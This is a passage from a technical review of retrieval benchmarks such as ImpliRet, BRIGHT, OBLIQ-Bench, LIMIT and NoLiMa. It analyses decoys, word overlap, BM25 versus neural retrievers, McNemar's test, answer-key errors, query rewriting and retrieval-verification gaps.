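A system that is good at matching dates should therefore do worse than one that ignores them. If it always ranks the decoy first and the rest of the set in random order, the expected nDCG@10 falls from 15.1 to 12.3 for forum posts and 12.6 for chats. Systems other than ReasonIR scored from 11.76 to 14.16 on forum dates and from 10.20 to 12.24 on chat dates, mostly nearer to these lower figures than to 15.1. Keyword search can match the dates only partially, because the query has "October 06, 2024" and the timestamp has "2024-10-06". BM25 can match the "06" and the "2024", but not "October" to "10".

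The decoys make the date items a better test in one respect, because matching now leads to a wrong answer and inference to the right one. They also make low scores harder to interpret. A retriever that scores 12 on dates may be unable to subtract seven days from 13 October, or it may match 6 October so strongly that it picks a decoy with that date. If Taghavi and colleagues had dated the messages to days that no query mentions, these two explanations would be easier to tell apart.

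The algorithm for the forum dates draws twenty days for each thread, but the table of contents for the benchmark lists thirty posts. The token counts support thirty, since 212,502 tokens at an average of 141 per post comes to about 1,500 posts, or 50 threads of thirty. If threads had only twenty posts, the matching floor would be 22.7, and ReasonIR's score of 18.33 would be no sign of inference.

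### Problems with the filters and checks

Contriever was used to help select the landmarks and was then one of the systems tested. Landmarks that it placed close to their countries were removed, so its score is partly a result of the selection. This makes it risky to compare Contriever with Dragon+ or ReasonIR, which were not used to choose the items. The selection also lowers the scores of any other retriever that links the same places as Contriever. Llama 3.3 70B was likewise used to filter landmark names and later tested as one of the language models that answered the questions. Filtering with a model that isn't being tested would avoid the problem.

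The filter is probably not the only reason for Contriever's low score, though. Contriever still beats BM25 by three points on forum landmarks. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well retrievers link related things in a large random sample of Wikipedia entries that had not been filtered this way. It took pairs that Wikidata connects, such as a church and its architectural style, and checked whether a search for one would place the other in the top 50 of 800 candidates, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Contriever managed about 11% according to the paper's main figure, but the error rates in one of its tables imply 23%. The same table implies 50% for ReasonIR, which fits its lead on forum landmarks.

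The check on the finished documents also has a gap. After Gemma writes a text, a second model tries to recover the facts behind it, and Taghavi and colleagues discard the text if the model fails. The model has to calculate the price for price items and give the calendar date for dates in chats, but for landmarks it only has to name the place. It doesn't have to identify the country or check whether anything else in the text gives the country away.

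Gemma's instructions forbade mentioning other locations, but they encouraged the model to use details of the speaker's personality and to describe an activity at or next to the landmark, such as a visit to "the dance studio just behind St. Mary's Church". A remark about the food, the weather or the local currency could hint at the country, and a neural retriever might detect that hint where BM25 could not. To test for this, someone could blank out the landmark in each post and ask a model to guess the country.

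Wei and colleagues mention ImpliRet as an example of a trade-off. Language models can produce benchmarks on a large scale, but the results may contain hallucinations, and validation is often limited. The landmark set is also smaller than it looks, because the 3,000 queries in the two styles draw on the same 100 facts about where things are.

### Giving a language model the right document

To check that the items can be answered, Taghavi and colleagues gave three language models the query with the right document, either alone or among other documents from its set. The scores are ROUGE-1 recall, in percent.

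| Documents supplied | Model | Landmarks | Prices | Dates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o4-mini | 92.34 | 92.45 | 93.44 | 92.74 |
| 1 | GPT-4.1 | 93.24 | 92.12 | 84.90 | 88.05 |
| 1 | Llama 3.3 70B | 73.79 | 90.13 | 81.85 | 81.92 |
| 10 | o4-mini | 88.11 | 76.61 | 73.94 | 79.55 |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 | 62.21 | 23.86 | 15.59 | 35.06 |
| 10 | Llama 3.3 70B | 27.37 | 16.98 | 25.23 | 23.19 |
| 30 | o4-mini | 75.44 | 76.31 | 14.86 | 55.54 |
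| 30 | GPT-4.1 | 53.91 | 9.28 | 6.93 | 22.90 |
| 30 | Llama 3.3 70B | 17.43 | 4.42 | 10.29 | 10.71 |

The scores with one document show that the texts are readable and contain the answers, but they provide little evidence of inference. If Maeve's post is the only one provided, "Maeve" is the obvious answer to a question about who visited a museum, whatever the date.

Given all thirty documents at once, the model has to choose among them, as a retriever does once it has found the right name or topic. Random guessing would pick the right document 3.3% of the time. o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 75.44 on landmarks and 76.31 on prices, so most of these items are solvable for a system that reads the question and the documents together. Such a score is called a verification ceiling, and both are well above anything the retrievers achieved. The ceiling is probably higher today, since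 much stronger models have come out since o4-mini's release in April 2025.

*OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) reports a similar gap on very different material, including implicit stances, strategies of mathematical proof and half-remembered descriptions. Reasoning models easily recognised relevant documents shown to them, but retrievers failed to find them. Rewriting the query, searching in several rounds and using larger embedding models did not reliably help. On both benchmarks, retrieval scores can be low even when the documents are easy to judge.

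The date items don't fit this pattern, because o4-mini's score on them fell from 73.94 with ten documents to 14.86 with thirty. Taghavi and colleagues take the general decline as a sign that language models struggle to focus on the right evidence among many similar documents. But o4-mini's score on prices hardly changed between ten and thirty documents, even though thirty price chats are longer than thirty date chats (about 16,600 tokens against 14,400).

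The decoys may be a better explanation. Suppose a model chooses a decoy, meaning a wrong document that contains the date in the question, whenever it is given one, and otherwise always answers correctly. When Taghavi and colleagues supply ten documents, nine are a random sample of the 29 wrong ones, so the decoy is often missing. The model would be right for 70% of forum queries and 73% of chat queries with ten documents, but only 3% and 36% with all thirty. The averages across the two styles, about 71% and 20%, are fairly close to o4-mini's scores.

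The resemblance could be a coincidence, because the published scores don't show which wrong answers o4-mini gave. GPT-4.1 and Llama already scored below 26 on dates with ten documents, so they must have had other difficulties too. Still, the average of 55.54, which Taghavi and colleagues quote as evidence that the task remains hard, would be 75.9 without the date items.

### Newer retrievers, and inference before the search

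Better retrievers for landmarks were available than those in the original test. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi and colleagues ran eight neural retrievers on ImpliRet's landmark items, then tried adding Wikipedia text to the documents before indexing them.

Their method, ARGUS, first extracts the names in a document and predicts from each name's vector whether the retriever is likely to miss it. For the names at risk, it uses BM25 to look up two opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. In one version, it attaches each paragraph to a copy of the document and stores the copies beside the original. A post about Big Ben could come with a paragraph that gives Big Ben's location, so that the query and the stored text both mention the country. The table gives nDCG@10 before and after this step.

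| Retriever | Forum | Chat | Forum, with Wikipedia text | Chat, with Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 | 38.5 | 29.2 | 53.2 | 43.2 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 27.7 | 10.5 | 42.0 | 19.2 |
| BGE-M3 | 23.3 | 18.8 | 38.3 | 34.0 |
| Jina-v3 | 20.6 | 15.2 | 24.2 | 17.3 |
| Contriever | 18.3 | 15.2 | 24.9 | 22.8 |
| Reason-Embed | 11.0 | 2.4 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 10.8 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 7.3 |
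| GritLM-7B | 7.3 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 24.2 |

Contriever and ReasonIR score almost the same as in the original test, so the two sets of results seem comparable. NV-Embed-v2 scores far above the matching floor in both styles, even without the added text. Its results and BGE-M3's show that a dense retriever can beat the floor on chats, where none of the original six did. The claim that retrievers score no higher than about 15 on ImpliRet is therefore wrong for landmarks.

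Reason-Embed and Qwen3-Embedding score below the floor in both styles. Reason-Embed was designed for retrieval that requires reasoning, yet it scores 2.4 on chats, where matching the speaker's name alone would score 15.1. A low score on ImpliRet can therefore come from either poor matching or poor inference.

The added text raised every score in the table. Taghavi and colleagues checked in a separate comparison with BGE-M3 whether any extra text would have done the same. The average score over the two styles was 21.05 for the original documents, 21.74 with random Wikipedia paragraphs added, 23.10 when ARGUS expanded randomly chosen names from the document, and 36.15 when it expanded the names it had predicted to be at risk. The random paragraphs made almost no difference, so much of the original difficulty seems to have come from information that the documents lacked.

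A second version of ARGUS has a language model insert a description of up to five words after a name, for example "Swiss Catholic church in Zurich". This adds only one copy per document, but it raised ImpliRet scores by just 2.21 points, compared with 6.76 for whole paragraphs, averaged over all eight retrievers and over nDCG@5 and nDCG@10. Jina-v3 got worse, perhaps because such a short description often leaves out the country.

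Even with the Wikipedia paragraphs, the best score was 53.2. Some of the lookups probably fetched the wrong page, since ARGUS searches by name alone and a speaker called Alex shares that name with many people. All eight retrievers were neural, so it is unclear how BM25 would do on the expanded documents. If it did about as well, the remaining task would be mostly word matching.

*With Argus Eyes* leaves out the price and date items. An encyclopaedia would not help with them, since no article explains, for example, which date "seven days ago" refers to in a message of 13 October.

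## What follows when keyword search ties with or beats a neural retriever?

In the first test of ImpliRet, BM25 scored less than three points below the best newer system. A near-tie like this has at least four possible explanations, so it does not prove that a benchmark rewards only word matching. The explanations predict different results from further checks.

Keyword search may tie or win because the right documents share more words with the questions than the wrong ones do, despite the makers' precautions. It will then score well in absolute terms. Or the neural retriever may rely on shared words too, and so find and miss much the same documents as keyword search. Both systems may also fail because neither can do the inference. Both scores will then be low, but a stronger system that reads each question together with the documents will do well. Finally, the answer key may omit relevant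 documents or include irrelevant ones. The stronger system will then score badly too, and people who check the key will find mistakes in it.

Different explanations can hold for different items in the same benchmark. If BM25 beats the neural retriever, the neural retriever may have a weakness unrelated to inference, such as poor handling of rare names.

### Comparing two systems item by item

Take an invented benchmark of 200 questions with one right document each, and count a system as right when it ranks that document first.

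| | Neural right | Neural wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| BM25 wrong | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

BM25 scores 40% and the neural retriever 55%. McNemar's test, a standard test for two systems that answer the same items, checks whether the difference could be luck. It ignores the 130 items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. If the systems were equally good, the other 70 items would split about evenly, 35 to each. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

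χ² = (50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 900 / 70 = 12.9

Equally good systems would produce a value this high only about three times in 10,000, so the neural retriever's lead is probably real.

McNemar's test is less useful when the two systems tie. Suppose that keyword search with BM25 and a neural retriever each score 40% on 200 items. They may be right on the same 80 items and wrong on the same 120, in which case the neural retriever adds nothing to BM25. Or both may be right on 30 items, each alone on another 50, and neither on the remaining 70, in which case the neural retriever finds 50 documents that BM25 misses. McNemar's test finds no difference between the systems in either case, and a paper that reports only averages would show the same tie.

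Only the "neural only" items could be evidence of inference. BM25 can't infer, so matching words is enough to answer any item it gets right. A neural retriever that gets the same item right may have inferred the answer, but its score doesn't show that it did. Items that both systems miss give no evidence of inference either. In the first table, therefore, at most 50 of the neural retriever's 110 correct answers count as evidence of inference.

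Even on these 50, the neural retriever may have succeeded by matching "flat" with "apartment", by recalling which country a landmark is in, or by luck. Luck can explain many such successes on a benchmark built like ImpliRet. Suppose that both systems find the right group of thirty documents, rank them at random, independently of each other, and count as right when the correct document is in the top ten. Each is right a third of the time. Out of 200 items, the neural retriever will be right and keyword search wrong on 200 × 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 44, without any inference.

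Splitting the items by word overlap gives more information. One measure of overlap is the share of the question's content words that also occur in the correct document, with a cut-off chosen before anyone sees the scores. The 200 items in the first table might split like this.

| Items | Both right | BM25 only | Neural only | Neither | BM25 score | Neural score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with high overlap | 50 | 12 | 18 | 20 | 62% | 68% |
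| 100 with low overlap | 10 | 8 | 32 | 50 | 18% | 42% |

The neural retriever leads keyword search by 30 items overall. Low-overlap items account for 24 of the 30, so it is probably connecting texts that use different words. McNemar's χ² is 14.4 for the low-overlap items and 1.2 for the high-overlap items, where the difference could easily be chance. If the lead had come from the high-overlap items instead, the neural retriever might just be better at matching words.

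This measure of overlap leaves out the wrong documents. A question may share three words with the right document and five with a wrong one, and BM25 will then rank the wrong one higher. A better measure subtracts the question's highest overlap with any wrong document from its overlap with the right one.

### Near-ties on BRIGHT

*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,384 queries in twelve tasks. In seven tasks, each query is a Stack Exchange post, and the relevant documents are passages from web pages linked in a well-rated answer. Annotators had to agree that each passage helped answer the post. They also searched Google for the post's title or keywords and added pages on the same topic that didn't help. These pages are decoys for any system that matches words or topics. The other five tasks cover programming and mathematics, where a relevant document might be a solved problem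 that uses the same theorem.

BM25 ties only with small general-purpose neural retrievers. It averaged an nDCG@10 of 14.5 out of 100, and three neural retrievers with fewer than a billion parameters scored 13.7, 14.2 and 14.9. Larger and commercial models scored from 16.6 to 22.5. When Abdallah and colleagues repeated the test with more models, BM25 beat four of the five small ones. Diver, a newer retriever trained for reasoning, scored 29.4.

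The averages also hide large differences between tasks. SBERT, the small model that scored 14.9, beat BM25 22.7 to 12.5 on psychology and 20.0 to 10.4 on finding problems that use the same theorem. BM25 won 18.4 to 11.0 on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, probably because keyword search works well for exact function names and error messages.

Combining two systems gives indirect evidence of whether they find the same documents. In *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a version of BM25 that scored 14.8 and a dense retriever, BGE, that scored 13.8. They then put the scores that the two systems gave each document on the same scale and averaged them, and the combined system scored 17.7. If BGE had only repeated BM25's word matching, the combination would have gained little. But combining can also help when both systems rank the same right document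 fairly high and make different mistakes above it, so counting the items where only one system finds the right document would be better evidence.

Some systems that compete with BM25 use BM25 themselves. *DIVER* (Sun, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which BM25 supplies half of the retrieval score and a neural retriever supplies the other half. The full pipeline also rewrites queries and reranks results, so its score of 46.8 on BRIGHT does not measure neural retrieval alone.

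#### Which BM25?

When scores are close, the result can depend on the version of BM25. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues at first couldn't reproduce the published score of 14.5. They found that Su and colleagues had applied BM25's weighting to the query as well as to the documents.

In standard BM25, a word that occurs ten times in the query counts ten times as much as a word that occurs once. In the query-side version, each repetition adds less than the one before, as it does in a document. With the settings in this test, a word that occurs ten times in a query as long as the average document counts 1.74 times as much as a word that occurs once. The query-side version also squares the IDF, which gives rare words more weight. Both changes matter for BRIGHT, whose queries are often long posts with many repeated words.

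Standard BM25 scored 13.7 and the query-side version 14.8, or 14.5 with exact document lengths. BGE scored 13.8, which is 0.1 points above the standard version and 1 point below the query-side version. The difference between the two BM25 versions may be due to chance (p = 0.056 over the twelve tasks). On BEIR, the query-side version scored 1.6 points lower than the standard one, and over 75 tasks from six benchmarks it scored 0.8 lower. The query-side version can't be called better in general, and a paper that reports a one-point win or loss against "BM25" should say which version it used.

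#### Errors in the answer key

BRIGHT's collections contain many duplicates. The Stack Overflow task is the worst case, where 38% of the passages are surplus copies. Sometimes the answer key marks one copy as relevant and another as irrelevant, so a retriever that finds the second gets no credit. After Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues corrected this, average scores on the seven Stack Exchange tasks rose by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The strongest retriever gained the most because it had found more of the copies wrongly marked irrelevant. These corrections are too small to explain Diver's 15-point lead over BM25, but they are as large as some of the differences between BM25 and the small neural models.

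Wei and colleagues mention a cleaned version of the benchmark called BRIGHT-Plus. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) went further in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* and had experts check the passages marked relevant in the Stack Exchange tasks. They found that a "nontrivial portion" had little to do with the query. The experts removed those passages, added new ones, and recorded which aspect of the answer each passage supports. The new benchmark, BRIGHT-Pro, gives a retriever less credit for further passages on an aspect it has already covered.

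The revision almost eliminated ReasonIR's lead over BM25. On the original seven tasks, ReasonIR averaged 23.9 and BM25 17.2, by Abdallah and colleagues' figures. On BRIGHT-Pro, ReasonIR scored 41.0 and BM25 40.3, while the best retriever reached 68.0. Zhao and colleagues blame the fact that ReasonIR was trained to find one relevant passage per query instead of a varied set. The answer key and the scoring changed together, so how much each contributed is unclear. But the questions stayed the same, so the size of ReasonIR's lead depends on how the makers define and reward relevance.

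### When a language model writes the query

Su and colleagues also ran BRIGHT with a language model's reasoning as the query. They prompted the model to identify the essential problem, think step by step about what the relevant documents should contain, and draft an answer. Abdallah and colleagues measured the effect on a larger set of retrievers. These are some of their scores with GPT-4's reasoning.

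| Retriever | Original query | GPT-4's reasoning as the query |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.5 | 27.0 |
| SBERT | 14.9 | 17.7 |
| Contriever | 11.1 | 22.5 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 23.3 | 26.2 |
| ReasonIR | 24.1 | 30.2 |
| Diver | 29.4 | 32.3 |

BM25 gained 12.5 points, the most of any system, and overtook all but two of the thirteen neural retrievers in the study, though it still only matched words. Su and colleagues suggest that BM25 adapts easily to new kinds of query, whereas the long text from GPT-4 is unlike the queries that neural retrievers saw in training.

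The language model also supplies words the searcher didn't know. Someone who asks why a newly learned word turns up everywhere may never have heard of the Baader–Meinhof phenomenon. Once a language model adds that name to the query, keyword search can find the right page. A strong neural retriever may already connect the description with the page, so the added name helps it less.

#### Retriever or rewriter?

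Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025) kept BM25 as the retriever in *TongSearch-QR* and changed only the model that rewrote the query. BM25 scored 14.5 with the original queries, 26.5 with rewriting by GPT-4o and 30.2 with rewriting by o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, so the gains came from the rewriter. But the retriever also affects the score. When Abdallah and colleagues used GPT-4's text as the query, their retrievers scored from 17.7 to 32.3. A BRIGHT score with rewritten queries therefore depends on both the rewriter and the retriever, and researchers can credit an improvement to one only if they hold the other fixed.

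If BM25 is the retriever, any inference must have happened in the rewriter. But the rewriter may have recalled the answer instead of reasoning. In another test by Su and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.7 when it answered the Stack Exchange questions with no documents, and only 81.8 with all the relevant documents. A model that already knows this much can put many of the right terms into its draft answer. It may also have seen the original post and replies in training, since they are public.

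Su and colleagues checked for leaked training data. They trained a neural retriever, GritLM, further on the Stack Exchange material, and its average score barely changed, from 20.5 to 20.4, although its score rose 10.8 points on psychology and fell 7.3 on earth science. But this tested only the retriever, so it doesn't rule out that GPT-4 used memorized answers when it rewrote the queries. A better test of GPT-4's rewriting would use posts written after its training ended.

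Qin and colleagues trained their own query rewriter, a model with seven billion parameters, by rewarding it when its text was closer than the original query to the relevant documents, as measured by a dense retriever. The reward didn't depend on whether the reasoning was correct. With BM25, this small model scored 27.9 on BRIGHT, above GPT-4o's 26.5. The BRIGHT score therefore measures, to some extent, how well a rewriter can predict the content of a relevant page, which it can do by reasoning or through familiarity with similar questions and answers.

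Rewriting the query doesn't help on every task. When GPT-4o rewrote the queries, BM25's score rose from 18.9 to 53.6 on biology but fell from 24.4 to 19.3 on LeetCode, a set of programming problems, and from 6.2 to 3.9 on AoPS, a set of competition mathematics problems. Abdallah and colleagues found that average scores on LeetCode and AoPS fell with all five rewriters they tried. They suggest that the problems are already precise, so the extra text is mostly noise. A rewriter also can't easily predict the words of a relevant document that shares only a technique with the query.

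An agent is a language model that, unlike a rewriter, can search repeatedly and read the results. Zhao and colleagues tested ten retrievers both on single searches and as the search tool of an agent built on GPT-5-mini. BM25 came last on single searches but sixth, ahead of ReasonIR, when the agent wrote the queries over three rounds. The quality of the agent's final answers varied little across retrievers, from 4.07 to 4.31 out of 5, with BM25 at 4.12. A poor retriever can look adequate in such a system because the agent makes up for its weaknesses.

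### The retrieval-verification gap

When both BM25 and a neural retriever score close to zero, the item counts are of little use, because nearly every item is in the "neither" group. The items may be too hard for both systems, or the answer key may be wrong. *OBLIQ-Bench* separates these cases by asking a strong language model to judge the documents directly. For a task t, it defines the retrieval-verification gap as

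gap(t) = V − R

where V is the best score of a powerful model that reads the query and the documents together, and R is the best score of a system efficient enough to search the whole collection. V is an estimate of the verification ceiling.

For each query, the benchmark's makers pooled about 300 results from neural retrievers and added any relevant documents that were missing. GPT-5.2 ranked the pooled documents in shuffled batches of twenty. The top four from each batch went on to the next round, until the remaining documents fitted in one batch.

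The benchmark has five tasks. In one, a query might ask for tweets that implicitly link rising energy costs to a conflict abroad. In one relevant tweet, someone complains about the price of pet food and asks whether the food came through the Strait of Hormuz. A news-style tweet stating that disruption in the strait could raise prices counts as wrong, because the link is explicit. In another task, the query is a vague recollection of an exchange at a congressional hearing, without names or dates, and only one passage is right. The table gives nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

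| Task | BM25 | Best dense retriever | Agent | GPT-5.2 as verifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with an implicit stance | 0.002 | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.436 | 0.221 |
| Chats in which an AI made a certain kind of error | 0.006 | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.431 | 0.318 |
| Mathematics problems with the same technique | 0.029 | 0.147 | 0.207 | 0.329 | 0.122 |
| Prose by the same author | 0.077 | 0.164 | 0.061 | 0.515 | 0.351 |
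| Congressional hearings | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.183 | 0.913 | 0.730 |

The first three rows use "pooled" labels, which include relevant documents that a model found in the systems' results after the first round of labelling.

The hearings are the clearest example of a task that is hard for retrievers but has a sound answer key. If many of the labels were wrong, or several passages fitted each description equally well, GPT-5.2 could not have reached 0.913. It had an easier task than the retrievers because it chose from about 300 passages instead of 213,650, but ordering 300 passages at random would score only about 0.015. On three of the tasks, including this one, the makers also tested the best dense retriever on pools of the same size, and GPT-5.2 remained far ahead.

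The tweet results are harder to interpret. BM25's score is low partly because the makers told the model that wrote the queries not to reuse words from the tweets. Some of the neural retrievers' errors may also have little to do with inference. The makers note that LateOn, a late-interaction retriever, often returned tweets that state the requested stance openly, although the instruction was to find implicit expressions of it. The verifier's score of 0.436 may mean that the answer key contains many doubtful labels, or that GPT-5.2 had trouble with the task.

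The ceiling also depends on what the verifier is given. On the mathematics task, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.329 to 0.473 when it was also given the solutions. The labels were based on the solutions, so the lower score partly reflects missing information. A stronger verifier might raise any of these ceilings.

BRIGHT's AoPS task also has a large gap of this kind. The best dense retriever scored 0.20, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 as a reranker. BM25's low score there thus more likely reflects a hard search than a bad answer key. On most of the other existing benchmarks the makers checked, good retrievers came much closer to the verifier's score.

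#### Keyword search and writing style

In the authorship task, the query is a piece of prose, and the relevant documents are pieces by the same author on other subjects. BM25 scored 0.077 and beat two dense retrievers from the Qwen3 family, which scored 0.046 and 0.033. A writer's favourite words are part of their style, so a system that matches them is using some of the evidence the task is about rather than taking a shortcut in the usual sense.

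Rewriting the query with GPT-5.2 lowered the best dense retriever's score here from 0.164 to 0.018, probably because the rewrite kept the topic but lost the style. Whether a win for keyword search is suspicious depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

#### Did related models set both the labels and the ceiling?

Models from the GPT-5 family produced many of the labels and also set the ceiling, which could exaggerate the gap. GPT-5 selected the implicit tweets, described the stance of each, and graded the final matches. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5 labelled the errors in the chats, and GPT-5 identified the techniques in the mathematics problems. If these models make the same judgments where careful human readers would disagree, GPT-5.2 will match the labels too often. The makers say that experts oversaw every step, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

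The pooled labels could add to the problem, because GPT-5.2's own top results were among the documents considered for new labels. On the tweets, pooling raised the verifier's score from 0.331 to 0.436 and the agent's from 0.141 to 0.215, so the gap between them grew only from 0.190 to 0.221.

The main objection doesn't apply to two tasks. In the prose task, the label is the author. In the hearings task, each query describes a passage chosen in advance, so no model had to judge which passage is relevant. These two tasks have the largest gaps of the five, 0.351 and 0.730, so agreement between related models can't explain the gaps in general. The authorship result has a different weakness, because the prose comes from 64 researchers who publish online, and GPT-5.2 may have recognised some of them from its training data.

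### Neural retrievers that fail without any inference to do

A neural retriever can also lose to BM25 because it is bad at something simple, such as questions about named people, places and things. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021), the paper behind the EntityQuestions dataset, drew attention to this weakness. In *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, Shavarani and Sarkar (2024) looked up documents by the important names in the question instead of comparing the question with every document, and got more accurate answers to such questions. When keyword search wins on these questions, the result is evidence about the neural retriever's handling of names more than about reasoning.

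*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) compares the scores a retriever gives to different documents for the same query. It finds biases towards short documents, information near the beginning, and literal repetition of the query's wording, and shows that these biases can outweigh factual evidence in the ranking. A retriever with a strong literal bias could tie with BM25 on any benchmark because both would largely be matching words.

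Retrievers differ in how much they depend on exact wording. When Abdallah and colleagues replaced one to three words in BRIGHT's queries with synonyms, the score of ReasonIR, a retriever trained for reasoning, fell from 24.1 to 18.7, while GTE-Qwen2's rose slightly, from 23.3 to 24.5. The synonyms came from a dictionary-like database and may not always have suited the context, but both retrievers faced the same kind of change.

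BM25's most extreme win is on LIMIT, a dataset that *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) introduced. Each document lists things that a person likes, and each query asks a question such as "Who likes apples?" For each query, two of the 50,000 documents are relevant, and both contain the word in the query. BM25 was close to perfect, while the dense retrievers struggled to get even 20% of the relevant documents into their top 100.

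Weller and colleagues designed LIMIT around a mathematical limit on single vectors. Suppose that a collection has n documents, and that for every possible set of k documents some query should rank exactly that set on top. If the right documents must score higher than the others by at least 2γ, the number of dimensions d in the vectors has to satisfy

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The reason is that each set needs its own query vector, these vectors must be a certain distance apart, and a space with few dimensions has room for only so many. For any fixed d, a large enough collection will therefore contain sets that no query can retrieve.

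But this limit doesn't explain the scores on LIMIT. A small version of the dataset has 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs. With γ = 0.1, the formula requires at least three dimensions. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, without a language model, twelve dimensions were enough. The retrievers they tested have between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, but the best found less than 60% of the right documents in its top two. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that something else about the models must be at fault. Training a retriever on similar examples raised the share of right documents in its top ten from near zero to at most 2.8%, so unfamiliar material isn't the main cause. Perhaps a single vector is a poor way to store a long list of unrelated facts.

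Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly. LIMIT therefore has a wide gap between the dense retrievers and the verifier, like those on OBLIQ-Bench, even though "Who likes apples?" requires no inference. Only BM25's near-perfect score shows how easy the search is. A wide gap means that retrievers miss documents a good reader would recognise, but other evidence is needed to show that they miss them because they lack inference.

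Weller and colleagues then replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while that of Qwen3's dense retriever fell by 38.9%. BM25 now did worse than most of the dense retrievers, although answering the questions still required only knowing that two expressions mean roughly the same thing.

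## Does removing shared words leave inference as the only route?

Removing shared words blocks lexical matching but may leave routes other than inference open. The synonym test on LIMIT suggests this, because the new wording hurt keyword search without making the questions require any real inference.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed the shared words from a different kind of test, the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a language model reads a whole long text without a search engine. A tester inserts one sentence, the needle, into a long, unrelated text, the haystack, and asks the model about it. In the plain version, the question repeats words from the needle, and language models get nearly perfect scores.

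### The needles and the haystack

One of NoLiMa's needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" To answer, a reader has to know that the opera house is in Dresden (which may be recall more than reasoning) and assume that people have been to the city they live in. Modarressi and colleagues call this a one-hop question because they count only the links between the place in the needle and the place in the question. The two-hop version replaces Dresden with Saxony, the German state that contains it.

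Other needles are about diet. In one, Stuart "has been vegan for years". The one-hop question is who cannot eat fish-based meals, and the two-hop question is who cannot eat Brandade, a dish that contains fish.

The haystacks come from books, which could mention Dresden or describe another character who has been there. Modarressi and colleagues therefore looked for words close in meaning to the questions' keywords and for passages that suggested a different answer, and removed any that could mislead a model.

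The filter makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes other plausible answers. On ImpliRet, each landmark question has thirty candidate documents about thirty places. In a NoLiMa haystack, Yuki's sentence may be the only one that puts a character near an opera house or a German landmark. A model that loosely associates Dresden with opera could pick that sentence without knowing where the Semper Opera House is. This would be less likely to work if the text also had characters living beside landmarks in Munich, Hamburg and Cologne.

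### What the overlap score leaves out

Modarressi and colleagues measured overlap with ROUGE-1 precision, here the share of the question's words that also occur in the relevant text. This share is 0.069 for NoLiMa and 0.905 for the plain needle test. The Dresden question has six words and shares only "to" with Yuki's sentence, so it scores 1/6, or 0.17. The Brandade question shares no words with Stuart's sentence, so it scores 0.

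ROUGE counts only identical words. One question in *Context Rot* (2025), a report by the search software company Chroma, is "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle contains "the best writing tip I received from my college classmate was". Nine of the question's twelve words recur, for a score of 0.75, but ROUGE treats "advice" and "tip" as unrelated, as it does "got" and "received". It also treats "Dresden" and "Semper Opera House" as unrelated, although a model can learn to associate them from the many texts that mention them together.

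Small changes in wording also matter. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used an embedding model, the kind of network behind a dense retriever, to measure how close Stuart's sentence is to the Brandade question. Changing "mentioned that he has been vegan" to "mentioned being vegan" brought the two closer for most of the ten names they tried. Changing only the name also changed the distance. The word overlap is zero in all these versions, so ROUGE can't distinguish them.

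Chroma used a graded measure of similarity instead. It wrote eight needles for the same question, with similarities to the question from 0.445 to 0.775 (averaged over five embedding models). It then tested 18 language models on texts of increasing length. The models did well on short texts even with the least similar needles, but as the texts grew, their scores fell faster with those needles than with the more similar ones.

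Chroma notes that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs require outside knowledge as well as a match between different words. It designed its own needles to test the wording separately, and its result suggests that dissimilar wording alone can produce a decline like NoLiMa's. The less similar needles are also more ambiguous, so some may be worse answers, although good scores on short texts make this less likely.

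### Putting a literal cue back

Modarressi and colleagues tested twelve models advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 97.3% to 42.7%. At 32,000 tokens, ten of the twelve models scored less than half as high as on short texts.

They then varied the question. The direct version uses the needle's own words, as in "Who lives next to the Semper Opera House?" Another keeps the original question but offers four names to choose from. The table shows Llama's accuracy at 32,000 tokens.

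| Question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct | 98.5 |
| One-hop | 56.2 |
| Two-hop | 25.9 |
| One-hop, with four names offered | 93.1 |
| Two-hop, with four names offered | 87.2 |

The options add a literal cue, because the right name also occurs in the needle, and they limit the possible answers to four. If Llama could already answer 56.2% of the one-hop questions and picked at random among the four names for the rest, it would score 67.2%. The same calculation gives 44.4% for two-hop questions. Guessing therefore accounts for about 30% of each gain, and the literal cue probably accounts for much of the rest.

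However, the high scores with options don't prove that Llama made the inference. If the three wrong names are absent from the book, a model can ignore Dresden and pick the one name that is present, which would be entity matching. A stricter version would put all four names in the text, each beside a different landmark. The names would still help the model find the four sentences, but it would have to use the landmarks to choose between them.

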